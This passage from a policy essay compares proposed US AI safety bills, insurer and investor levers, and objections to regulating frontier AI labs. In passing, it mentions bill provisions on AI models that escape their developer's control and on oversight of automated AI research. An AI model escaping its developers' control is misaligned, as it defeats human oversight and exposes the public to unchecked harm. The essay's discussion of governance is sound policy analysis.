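| FRONTIER Act, July text | Outside auditors, and licensed organisations for the very largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
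| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that an emergency order under FRONTIER could suspend a model's training or internal use as well as its release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless renewed. Orders could apply to any developer above 10²⁶ operations, including one without revenue. But officials would struggle to spot a danger at such a lab, because it wouldn't have to send them audits or risk summaries. Trahan has since revised the bill.

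Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

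In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that the evaluators would not need a licence. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". That seems likely, since a lab would choose and pay its own evaluator. Hashim also points out that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm from leaving it available.

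He does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on security, on models that escape their developer's control, and on AI that automates AI research. Those provisions would matter at Discovery Loop and Mirendil. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The MONITOR Act's main check comes before release, so a lab could avoid it by not releasing its model. The SAFE AI Act fits neolabs better because its evaluators would test models before internal use too. It could also limit how fast a lab's models improve and require people to oversee automated research. But Hashim and his co-authors note that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. That is a long delay compared with the five months Mirendil took to go from its launch to a $1 billion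 round.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal rules, says the Trump administration already regularly prevents model releases based on unspecified criteria. The Institute for Law & AI objects that officials are using legal powers that weren't designed for AI, without giving companies due process. A law with published criteria would therefore help labs as well as the public.

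Strict bills may be hard to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. A rule requiring a few documents from well-funded labs probably has a better chance of passing than licensing.

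### Insurers and the backers of venture funds

An insurer has a reason to check what it covers. In the 1890s, fire insurers paid for a laboratory that tested electrical equipment and later became UL Solutions. The startup AI Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Employees of both companies helped write the AVERI paper.

If a $1 million safety review would halve a lab's 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, an investor with $100 million in the lab has too little at stake to pay for it, because the review would save the investor only $500,000 on average. An insurer that would have to pay out up to $500 million would save $2.5 million on average, so it would insist on the review, but it would still ignore the $49.5 billion of harm above its limit.

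But a neolab with no customers has little reason to buy such a policy. Investors could require one, or legislators could make developers liable for more of the harm they cause. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Even then, insurers could cover only part of a catastrophe, as Anthropic warned its investors.

Pension funds and university endowments supply much of the money that venture firms invest. Before committing to a new fund, they could ask whether the firm requires AI labs to accept stop conditions and outside evaluation. The Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, already publishes a questionnaire that investors can send to private equity managers, and a similar one could include a few questions about AI labs.

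Large pension funds also have a financial reason to ask, because they own shares in thousands of other companies that an AI disaster could damage. If a group of them owned 1% of everything at risk in the insurance example, the review would save them $2.5 million on average. But the most successful venture firms turn away money, so a pension fund that asks awkward questions can lose its place in a venture fund, just as an investor can lose a deal. The backers of the few largest firms would therefore have to act together, though a few agreements would then have a large effect.

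### Objections

**Giving more people access to a lab's secrets makes leaks more likely.** This objection applies mainly to audits and model tests, since most of the documents due at founding contain no research. The July FRONTIER Act would let labs require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy anything. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, so a company with very valuable secrets evidently finds the risk tolerable. A regulator that stored every lab's full test results together would be an attractive target for theft, so it should inspect the most sensitive results at the lab.

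Bessen and his colleagues found that many startups with ethical AI principles had never given anything up to follow them. A safety plan could easily become a similar formality. Drills, break-in tests and an evaluator's right to publish are harder to fake because they can expose a lab's failures. They make a founder's carelessness easier to detect, though they won't correct it.

Regulation could favor incumbents. Compliance costs that a lab with $1 billion would hardly notice could ruin a small startup. Exempting labs below a spending threshold solves that problem, but it doesn't stop large companies from shaping the rules, as Anthropic tried to do with its draft, or from booking most of the few qualified evaluators. A new lab that has to wait six months for an evaluator could fall badly behind, so the government should offer to test its model if no private evaluator can start within a few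 weeks.

**Labs moving abroad.** Some labs might leave the US to escape strict rules, though there seems to be no good estimate of how many. A lab that left would still have to follow American rules on the models it sells to American customers. A lab that sells nothing could move more freely, but it would still need staff, chips and investors. Investors' contracts, including tranche agreements, would still apply if a lab moved to Paris or Abu Dhabi.

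Most of the founders whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed thought investors couldn't evaluate an AI system. But investors could hire an evaluator, just as they rely on others to audit accounts and check patents. If ten investors split a $2 million evaluation equally, each would pay $200,000. The US venture capital association, which added tranche terms to its model contracts in 2025, could also add safety milestones. Asking for them would then be standard, although a popular founder could still strike them out.
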